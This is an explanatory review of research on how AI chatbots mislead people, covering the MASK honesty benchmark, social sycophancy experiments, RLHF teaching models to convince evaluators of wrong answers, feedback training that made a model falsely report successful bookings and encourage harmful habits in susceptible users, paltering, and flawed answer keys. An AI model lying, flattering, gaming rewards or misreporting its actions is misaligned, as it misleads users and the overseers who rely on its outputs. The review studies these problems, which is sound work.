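The model first receives a "pressure prompt", which gives it a reason to say something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. Its answer is the statement, S. The researchers then ask about the same proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, B. Another language model converts every answer into a definite value, and a program compares the values. The model counts as lying if S differs from B, and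 as inaccurate if B differs from the ground truth. A model that dodges the question or has no consistent belief does not count as lying.

The researchers tested 30 models. Among the ten whose rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often, on 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, on 26.6%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. No model in their main comparison was explicitly honest on more than 46%, although highly capable models tended to be accurate on over 70%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are out of date, but the opposite trends show why an accuracy score can't be used to measure honesty.

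To check the method, Ren and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's labels on 150 examples, and the final human verdict matched the automatic one 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of clear cases. Instructing a model to be honest helped only somewhat, lowering the lie rate of the small model Llama-2-7B by about 12 percentage points.

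Smith and colleagues question whether all of these cases are lies. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. An actor who speaks false lines isn't lying to the audience. The researchers also had several Google models rate how plausible such prompts would be in real use, and most rated them much less plausible than prompts from real users. Ren and colleagues had tried to exclude obvious role-play, but some evidently remained.

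Prompts can also change the belief that the benchmark assumes is fixed. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. If the prompt really changed what Gemini "believed" about its identity, Gemini was honest when it said it was Qwen.

For the applicant, the bigger limitation is that MASK uses no human readers, so its assumption that a false press statement would mislead its audience is untested. It also tests only for explicit falsehoods, so a model could score perfectly while giving every user the true but potentially misleading answer that shops sell St John's wort without a prescription.

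### Sycophancy and its effect on users

Studies of sycophancy come closer to what the applicant needs, because several measure its effects on people. Earlier work looked mainly at the models. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. Research at that time mostly treated sycophancy as agreement with a user's explicit claim, such as a wrong answer to a factual question.

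*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a broader behavior that it calls social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", a reply that they did nothing wrong rejects their claim but still tells them what they hope to hear.

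The researchers tested 11 models on requests for advice. On general questions, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the person did behave badly, and the models said the person was not at fault in 51% of these. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one exchange about a person who hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

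Two experiments then measured the effect on users. In one, 804 people read an account of a conflict in which most humans had blamed the writer. They then read a sycophantic or non-sycophantic reply and answered questions as if they were the writer. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds. On seven-point scales, sycophancy raised people's ratings of how right they had been by about 2 points in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. It lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 1.45 and 0.49 points. In both experiments, people also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted that model more, and were more willing to use it again.

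The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion. These are good experiments on influence, but it is less clear that they show people acquiring false beliefs, because nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel between friends. The researchers also chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live chats, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

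*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tests the point in a setting where there is a right answer. Novices worked on problem-solving tasks with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and rated their confidence in a set of statements before and after. The less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones, and the overall difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = .005). The more sycophantic chatbot failed mainly by leaving existing mistakes in place, which a study that counted only new false beliefs would miss.

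People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default behaviour raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the rule, much as showing them only evidence that fitted their guess did. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related problem, in which students rely too much on a chatbot's feedback because they don't notice that it depends on what they told it.

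An ordinary chatbot can have a moderating benefit that a sycophantic one lacks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that, compared with a control group, people who leaned towards one side of a question moved back towards the middle after talking to an ordinary chatbot. After conversations with a more sycophantic one, the shifts were too small to distinguish from zero.

People can recognise strong sycophancy when researchers ask them to rate it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), they rated the chatbots designed to be sycophantic much higher than the others for uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, but only moderately higher for excitement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) tests whether warnings help, using simulated users who update their beliefs perfectly. Warned users spiralled into confident error much less often than unwarned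 ones, but they still generally did so more often with a chatbot whose false answers favoured their views than with one whose false answers were unrelated to them. Real users reason less well than the simulated ones, so a warning label probably wouldn't be enough to protect them.

How well an experiment's results apply to ordinary use depends heavily on how sycophantic its chatbot is. The most sycophantic version in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) is instructed never to say that the user is wrong, an instruction few companies would give a product. Cheng and colleagues checked that their chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, which makes their results easier to apply.

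### Harms that don't depend on a false belief

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) focus on harms that build up through repeated use. These include overreliance, social manipulation and inappropriate relationships with AI systems. They imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Every reply would pass a safety test, yet the system gradually shapes the student's decisions and emotional dependence. The student may not believe anything false about the companion.

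Harmful uses of AI models differ in what the user wants and who is harmed. A user may deliberately misuse a model, for example to plan a biological attack. A user may also be harmed by relying on an empathetic chatbot and putting off professional help. Or a user may harm someone else, as when a manager trusts a model's biased judgement and unfairly rejects a job applicant. A study of the manager's beliefs might detect the mistake, but its participants would not include the applicant.

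Ibrahim and colleagues find three faults in existing safety tests:

- Most tests are static. They score single replies to single prompts, so they miss effects that accumulate, as well as behaviour that appears only after several turns. Tests that do use longer conversations often assume a malicious user.
- They treat all users as one "universal" user. People differ in expertise, language and state of mind, and models adapt to them. Some studies have found that models give more toxic replies to African American English than to Standard American English.
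- They lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are supposed to measure. Finding manipulative language in a reply doesn't show that it changed anyone's decision.

They want researchers to build tests around realistic uses, trace how a model's behaviour affects people, and measure those effects directly in people's beliefs, feelings, actions and quality of work. Researchers could use controlled experiments, records of real conversations or simulated users. Experiments are best at showing cause, but they are expensive and artificial. Once an experiment has shown that a pattern of language harms people, though, developers can screen for it cheaply without recruiting anyone. Records of real conversations are more realistic, but companies rarely share them and they raise privacy problems.

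The applicant's design fixes the third fault, and it also fixes part of the second if she matches questions to volunteers. One conversation per volunteer would still be too short to show what happens to the student.

### Whether intent matters

Smith and colleagues give the best reason for treating intentional deception separately. Researchers can measure sycophancy from a model's behaviour, so developers can probably reduce it by adjusting ordinary post-training. A model that deceived strategically and could detect when it was being tested might behave well during the test and badly afterwards, and then the usual measurements would fail. Smith and colleagues add that other forms of deception can do harm and are worth preventing.

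Their argument shows that intentional deception is harder to detect, not that unintentional misleading is merely a quality problem. A rule that safety problems require intent would exclude the accidents that Amodei and colleagues began with. A patient who takes the wrong dose is equally ill whichever type of misleading answer in the table caused the mistake. Evans and colleagues likewise say that the harms of AI lies don't depend on whether the system believes its false claims.

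A more promising way to separate safety from quality is to ask whether users can notice the fault and how badly it can hurt them. If a chatbot is slow or writes clumsy prose, users complain or leave, which gives the company a reason to improve it. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred and trusted the model that was distorting their judgement, so a company guided by customer satisfaction would tend to make the problem worse. Companies can still respond to other evidence, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but somebody has to collect it. I think it is reasonable to call the problem one of safety if the false belief concerns a drug or a melanoma, whatever the model's goal was, though "quality" seems the better word if the belief concerns the year penicillin was discovered.

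Intent would matter more to a funder who cares only about catastrophe, for the same reason as with the coding agent that misreported its tests. To interest that funder, the applicant could also ask the model her medical questions neutrally, much as MASK does, and record which of the answers that misled her volunteers contradicted its answers to the neutral questions.

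## How training on human approval can teach a model to mislead

RLHF rewards approval, and people sometimes approve wrong answers, so a developer who only wants a helpful assistant could still train one that misleads. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They use the term "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") for when a model gets better at convincing people it is right without being right more often.

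### Three rewards

Their explanation depends on three different scores that the same answer can receive:

- R* is correctness, which is what the developer really wants. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, so it is too expensive to use on a large scale.
- R-human is the judgement of individual people who are short of time. They rely on shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and may approve an answer because it is assertive, long or flattering.
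- R-train is the score that the training procedure uses. Asking a person about every answer would also cost too much, so developers use a cheap automatic substitute, usually a reward model.

Training on human approval can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Suppose raters judge answers about a long report they have no time to read. They approve 70% of the well-argued answers and 40% of the badly argued ones, whether or not the answers are right. A reward model fitted to their judgements will give well-argued answers higher scores. At first, half of the language model's answers are right and a fifth are well argued, so the raters approve 46% of them (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40%). Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Once 90% of the answers are well argued, the raters approve 67%, although still only half are right. Because the raters can't distinguish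 right answers from wrong ones, they now approve 67% of the wrong answers too.

Human raters catch some errors, so correct answers usually earn more reward, and training pushes the model towards being right as well as being persuasive. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the reward comes from correctness and how easily the model can learn to get more answers right. When a small model is trained on a hard problem, learning to argue more convincingly may be much easier than learning to answer correctly.

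Reward hacking often produces outputs that get a high automatic score but that people can see are bad. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising program trained on an automatic measure of summary quality. Its summaries scored well but were barely readable, and anyone who looked at them would have rejected them. The problem is harder to catch if human evaluation (R-human) has the same weakness as the training reward (R-train), because then the people checking the outputs are fooled too.

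### The experiment

Wen and colleagues used two tasks for which they could compute R* automatically. In the reading task, QuALITY, the model receives a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and it must choose one and argue for it. A panel of readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, APPS, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

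The researchers used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained each model to imitate good examples, then applied reinforcement learning and compared each model before and after that step.

The researchers tried two versions of R-train for reading. One was a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The other was a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. For programming, there weren't enough human judgements to fit a reward model. A pilot study had found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This substitute predicted evaluators' judgements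 better than true correctness did (correlation of 0.59 against 0.49), and almost as well as one evaluator's judgement predicted another's (0.63).

The researchers recruited 35 evaluators for the reading task through the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience judged the programs. Each task used 250 questions. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, and could consult the passage as they did so. They had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

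Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the evaluators' judgements considerably:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
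| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An evaluator who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time, so with the task-specific reward people ended up doing worse than chance.

Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain these results. The average rise was statistically significant in each case, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), where there were ten evaluators. Evaluators also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's output. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

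### The false approval rate

The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that people judge to be right, which Wen and colleagues call the human false positive rate. As a formula, it is

P(approved | wrong) = wrong outputs approved ÷ all wrong outputs

Evaluators approved 41% of the model's wrong answers to the reading questions before it was trained with the task-specific reward, and about 65% afterward. They had the same passages and the same three minutes in both cases. The researchers calculated the rates only on questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

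The rate covers only wrong answers, whereas the error rate in the table also counts right answers that evaluators failed to approve. With the task-specific reward, overall approval rose by 6 points while approval of wrong answers rose by 24. The two figures cover different sets of questions, but the gap suggests that evaluators also became less likely to approve right answers.

Users would probably most like to know how often the answers they believe turn out to be wrong. That depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and people believe and approve 70 of the right ones. If they also approve 41 of the wrong ones, 41 of the 111 approved answers (37%) are wrong. If they approve 65 of the wrong ones, 65 of the 135 approved answers (48%) are wrong.

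### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with better-looking evidence. Both the trained and untrained versions invented quotations, but the untrained version's were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about moving funds towards open-access journals, the trained model backed a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases it quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, so looking up the quotation didn't expose the mistake. Its arguments were also more consistent. The untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed.

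In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. Rewarding a model for passing easy tests would be expected to have this effect. In one example, the evaluator missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but caught the error in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3%.

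The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. They also contained fewer of the errors that people look for first. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk could give every customer in a queue the right change. The untrained model's program checked the banknotes of the two previous customers even when there weren't two, and evaluators quickly spotted this. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

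Developers usually check a model's progress by reading some of its answers, and Wen and colleagues point out that developers are human evaluators too. Developers could therefore think a model is becoming more accurate when it is only becoming more persuasive, which is one reason to treat the problem as more than a product quality issue.

### Training on correctness, and trying to detect the problem

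If flaws in R-train cause the effect, training on R* should mostly remove it. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test, then had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, human approval rose slightly or fell, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with R-train. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for explaining well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This is good evidence that the flaws in R-train caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

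Wen and colleagues had less success detecting the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Other researchers had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. It separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues adapted the method and tried many settings, but even their best result on their own model was not much better than guessing.

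One possible explanation is that there was little to detect. A sleeper agent has learned when to write good code and when to write bad code, so its activations must encode that distinction. A model that has learned to write programs that pass easy tests may have nothing in its activations to indicate that a particular program is wrong. In that case it misleads the user without being dishonest, so a lie detector won't help.

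### A challenge to the evidence

The most detailed criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they re-ran it, they noticed that the models they trained on the reading task each gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then examined the original code and found two serious problems with the task.

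First, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could judge little except whether the argument sounded good. Second, the code cut each story to about 482 tokens before passing it to the language model during training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Without that information, the language model could only guess an answer and argue for it.

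They next gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement. Even with the shortened stories, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in the original set-up.

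The programming task had similar but milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment, the experiment with the task-specific reward, or any of the human evaluations.

The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, since real evaluators also work with limited information. This is partly right. A person with three minutes can't read a 5,000-token passage, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour. Many raters of medical or legal answers are in much the same position as a reward model that can't see the story. *ContextRL* (2026) also found that reward models caught more of the confident wrong answers when they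 had more reference material. But having limited time to check a story is different from never seeing it, and this defence doesn't explain why the language model should lose the story too. Chandna and colleagues add that the original paper never mentions these choices, although it presents its training as standard practice.

The criticism doesn't invalidate the human measurements. Real people did approve many more wrong answers after the model's training, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to mislead evaluators when its reward can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens in well-run training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

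The false approval rate in their corrected run is unknown because no people judged its answers. Accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose the false approval rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with the general reward. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers would have been wrong, and people would have believed about 24 of those. After training, 28 would have been wrong, and people would have believed about 20. Users would be misled slightly less often overall, but they would be worse at spotting the errors that remained. Both changes would be visible only if accuracy and the false approval rate were reported together.

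### Training on users' own ratings

RLHF evaluators are usually paid strangers about whom the model has no information. Companies can also train on feedback from their own users, such as a thumbs up, which costs them nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this using other language models to simulate users. (Micah Carroll worked on both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues.) They repeatedly let Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to the simulated users, collected good and bad ratings, and retrained the model on those ratings.

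In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful habit that tempted them, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for encouraging it. The model learned to encourage these habits, even though its developers had already trained it to be safe.

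Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background descriptions and gave harmful advice mainly to them, while treating everyone else appropriately. Averaging results over all users could easily hide this. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

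The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes backfired. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

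The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers chose situations where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. However, they found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. The study is best read as showing that this kind of training can produce such behaviour if some users reward it, not as estimating how many users are harmed.

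### Misleading without confusion

In the reading experiment, the model often lacked the information it needed to be right. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where the model did have the relevant information. The paper takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

In one experiment, researchers simulated a shop where an AI assistant helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The assistant has a table of product details, but the customer can see only prices. The table either showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or omitted this information. The researchers compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. When the table omitted the information, the share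 of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

The researchers also asked whether the training had confused the model about the facts. They estimated its internal belief from the probability it gave to each option when they put the question as multiple choice, then calculated

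Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it claims the statement is true. An index near 0 means that its claims closely follow its beliefs, or consistently reverse them as a systematic liar's would. An index near 1 means that its claims have almost nothing to do with its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it". That is dishonesty, although nobody had rewarded false statements as such.

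Training also increased paltering, the paper's term for misleading people with selective truth. The researchers estimated how much each tactic reduced the value evaluators got from their purchases, and the reduction associated with paltering nearly doubled after RLHF.

These results have their own limitations. Another language model classified the assistant's statements, and the measure of belief assumes that a multiple-choice answer shows what the model "really" estimates. The reward was also unusually narrow. It didn't account for how much less satisfied a customer would be on finding out a week later that the television has no 8K screen.

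### Other people and newer training methods

All the models in these training experiments are small by current standards, and most date from 2023 or 2024. A more capable model can more often earn its reward by being right, which should reduce the problem on questions it can answer. But on questions still too hard for it, its errors may be more convincing. The experiments with 7-billion-parameter models can't show which effect is larger in today's products.

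The people in the Wen experiment also differ from ordinary users. They were experienced readers and programmers, and the researchers had removed candidates who just agreed with the model or were careless. They knew their job was to find errors, and they earned more for finding them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has less knowledge and usually isn't looking for a mistake, so they might approve more wrong answers. But they may also have all evening to look for a second opinion, while the evaluators had three or ten minutes. Wen and colleagues did not vary evaluators' ability, so the applicant couldn't use the experiment's percentages to predict what her volunteers would believe.

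Developers now rely more on automatic checks of correctness, as Lambert describes, and this should help where the checks are good. But the programming experiment shows that an automatic check can fail when it tests too little, even with no human ratings during training. Rewarding programs that passed two easy tests led to errors that people missed, and requiring programs to pass all the tests largely avoided this. A developer can add more tests to a programming problem, but training on most medical questions still depends heavily on whether an answer convinces a person or scores well with a reward model.

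## How the right answer is established

To show that a chatbot misled a volunteer, the applicant has to know the right answer better than both the volunteer and the chatbot did. If her answer is wrong, she may record a false belief where there was none, or miss a real one. Researchers call the answer they use for scoring the "ground truth", and a full set of these answers an "answer key". People make these keys, and they contain mistakes.

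A researcher can establish the right answer by asking a panel of experts, running a program against tests, planting the errors herself, writing scenarios with fixed answers, or waiting to see what happens. These methods differ in cost and in the kinds of mistakes they produce.

### Panels of experts

Researchers usually have several experts judge each answer with no time limit, then combine their verdicts. For the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people decided the correct answer to each question, and they only had to read a story carefully. Medical and programming questions need specialists, who cost more.

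Programming gives an idea of how long this takes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review short pieces of code that ChatGPT had written. A typical review took about 50 minutes. At that pace, reviewing 500 answers three times each would take 1,250 hours.

Even careful reviewers miss errors. McAleese and colleagues had a language model criticise ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever the model reported a problem, they showed the criticism to contractors, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed such "flawless" answers without help, they gave a similarly poor verdict to only 6%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which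 the model reported a problem. But they suggest that two reviewers sometimes agree an answer is right because both have missed the same error.

### Agreement beyond chance

A panel whose members keep contradicting each other can't provide a reliable key, so researchers report how often the members agree. Raw agreement can be flattering. Two doctors who each call 90% of answers correct will agree on about 82% of them even if they hand out their verdicts at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

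κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of answers on which the two doctors agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the doctors agree on 91% of the answers and the share expected by chance is 82%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

Kappa can also be low when raters agree on nearly every item. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians checked the labels that a language model had attached to health queries. They agreed on whether a label was reasonable for 92–95% of the queries, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. Both clinicians approved nearly all the labels, so chance would have produced almost as much agreement. Suppose each clinician approves 97 labels out of 100 and they reject different ones. They agree on 94, but the agreement expected by chance is 94.2,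 so kappa is just below zero.

The applicant could easily run into this if her chatbot is nearly always right, so she should publish the raw agreement alongside kappa and the number of answers the experts marked wrong.

### How far physicians agree

The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it contains 5,000 realistic scenarios covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Physicians wrote criteria that a good reply should meet, such as asking for a missing detail or sending the person to hospital, rather than a single right answer for each scenario. GPT-4.1 checks each reply against these criteria.

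To check whether GPT-4.1 graded fairly, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 of these criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce much of their agreement. A rough calculation from these figures gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of a little under 0.4. OpenAI's comparison, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, put agreement between physicians at 55–75%. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

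The small number of judges was also a weakness. Exactly two physicians gave a verdict in 94% of the cases, so most disagreements were ties.

Ten physicians agreed better in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where they judged the correctness of five models' answers to a core set of 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61. On a larger set, the researchers asked another physician to rate 2,770 answers that the earlier ratings had left unresolved, and this settled 91.6% of them. However, an extra rating doesn't prove that the resulting verdict is right.

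The two studies asked for different judgments, which probably explains part of the gap. Judging whether an answer is correct is narrower than judging whether a reply asks for enough context or expresses enough doubt. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed most often, 30% of the time, on criteria about seeking context.

Borgohain and Mariathas studied why the physicians disagreed and found that removing unusual graders would hardly help, because differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had already sorted some of the scenarios by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The graders disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those where medicine has no clear answer, and 28.0% of those with missing context or ambiguous wording. Most of the variation remains unexplained, but the applicant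 can still act on this result, because she can add a patient's age or medicines to a scenario far more easily than she can settle an open medical question.

Recent models make it harder to rely on one doctor to write the answer key. *HealthBench Professional* (OpenMFM, 2026) describes OpenAI's follow-up to HealthBench, a test built from clinicians' conversations. At least three physicians adjudicated every example over three rounds of review. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI claims that its model GPT-5.4 beat physicians on this test, even though they had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI was testing its own product on its own benchmark, but if the claim is even roughly right, a key written by one doctor could contain more mistakes than the chatbot's answers. A panel can still do better than its individual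 members, because they can check sources and correct each other, and because it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) raises a similar doubt. A second panel of experts rescored some of the study's hospital diagnoses, and a jury of language models matched the original panel's scores more closely than the second panel did, though the second panel scored only 30 cases. Borgohain and Mariathas discuss a comparable result from another study and suspect that models grade more consistently than people but don't have better judgement. Scores used as an answer key need to be correct as well as consistent.

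### Automatic tests of programs

A programmer can replace the panel with tests that run the code and compare its output with the expected result. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out in its *Research Update* (2025) that such tests are fast, can be reused and don't require anyone to read the code. It adds that many goals are hard to express as a test.

SWE-bench is a set of problems from real open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and the text of an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. It must write a patch, meaning a change to the code, without seeing the tests used to check it. Some of these tests check that the patch resolves the issue, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

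OpenAI knew that the original set had faults. In 2024 it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Developers widely used this set to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that faults had survived the review. The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of these 138 problems.

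The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required details missing from the issue. In one problem, the task was to make a tool called Pylint use Python's type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests tried to import a function named `get_annotation` because the original programmer had written one, so a patch that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three, so a model that fixed only the described fault would fail.

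OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, so 59.4% isn't the error rate for the whole set. But that figure does imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three of the projects reviewed a small sample of patches that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only one of 27 issues. The two results are compatible if overly strict tests are mostly on problems that models rarely pass.

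OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks from 731. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the whole set). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and based on their reviews, 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

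This audit also found tests lenient enough to pass incomplete patches. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review found it in 4.1%. The best models' pass rate on the set had risen to 80.3%, so if about 30% of the tasks were broken, models must have passed some of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests were lenient or the models guessed an unstated requirement.

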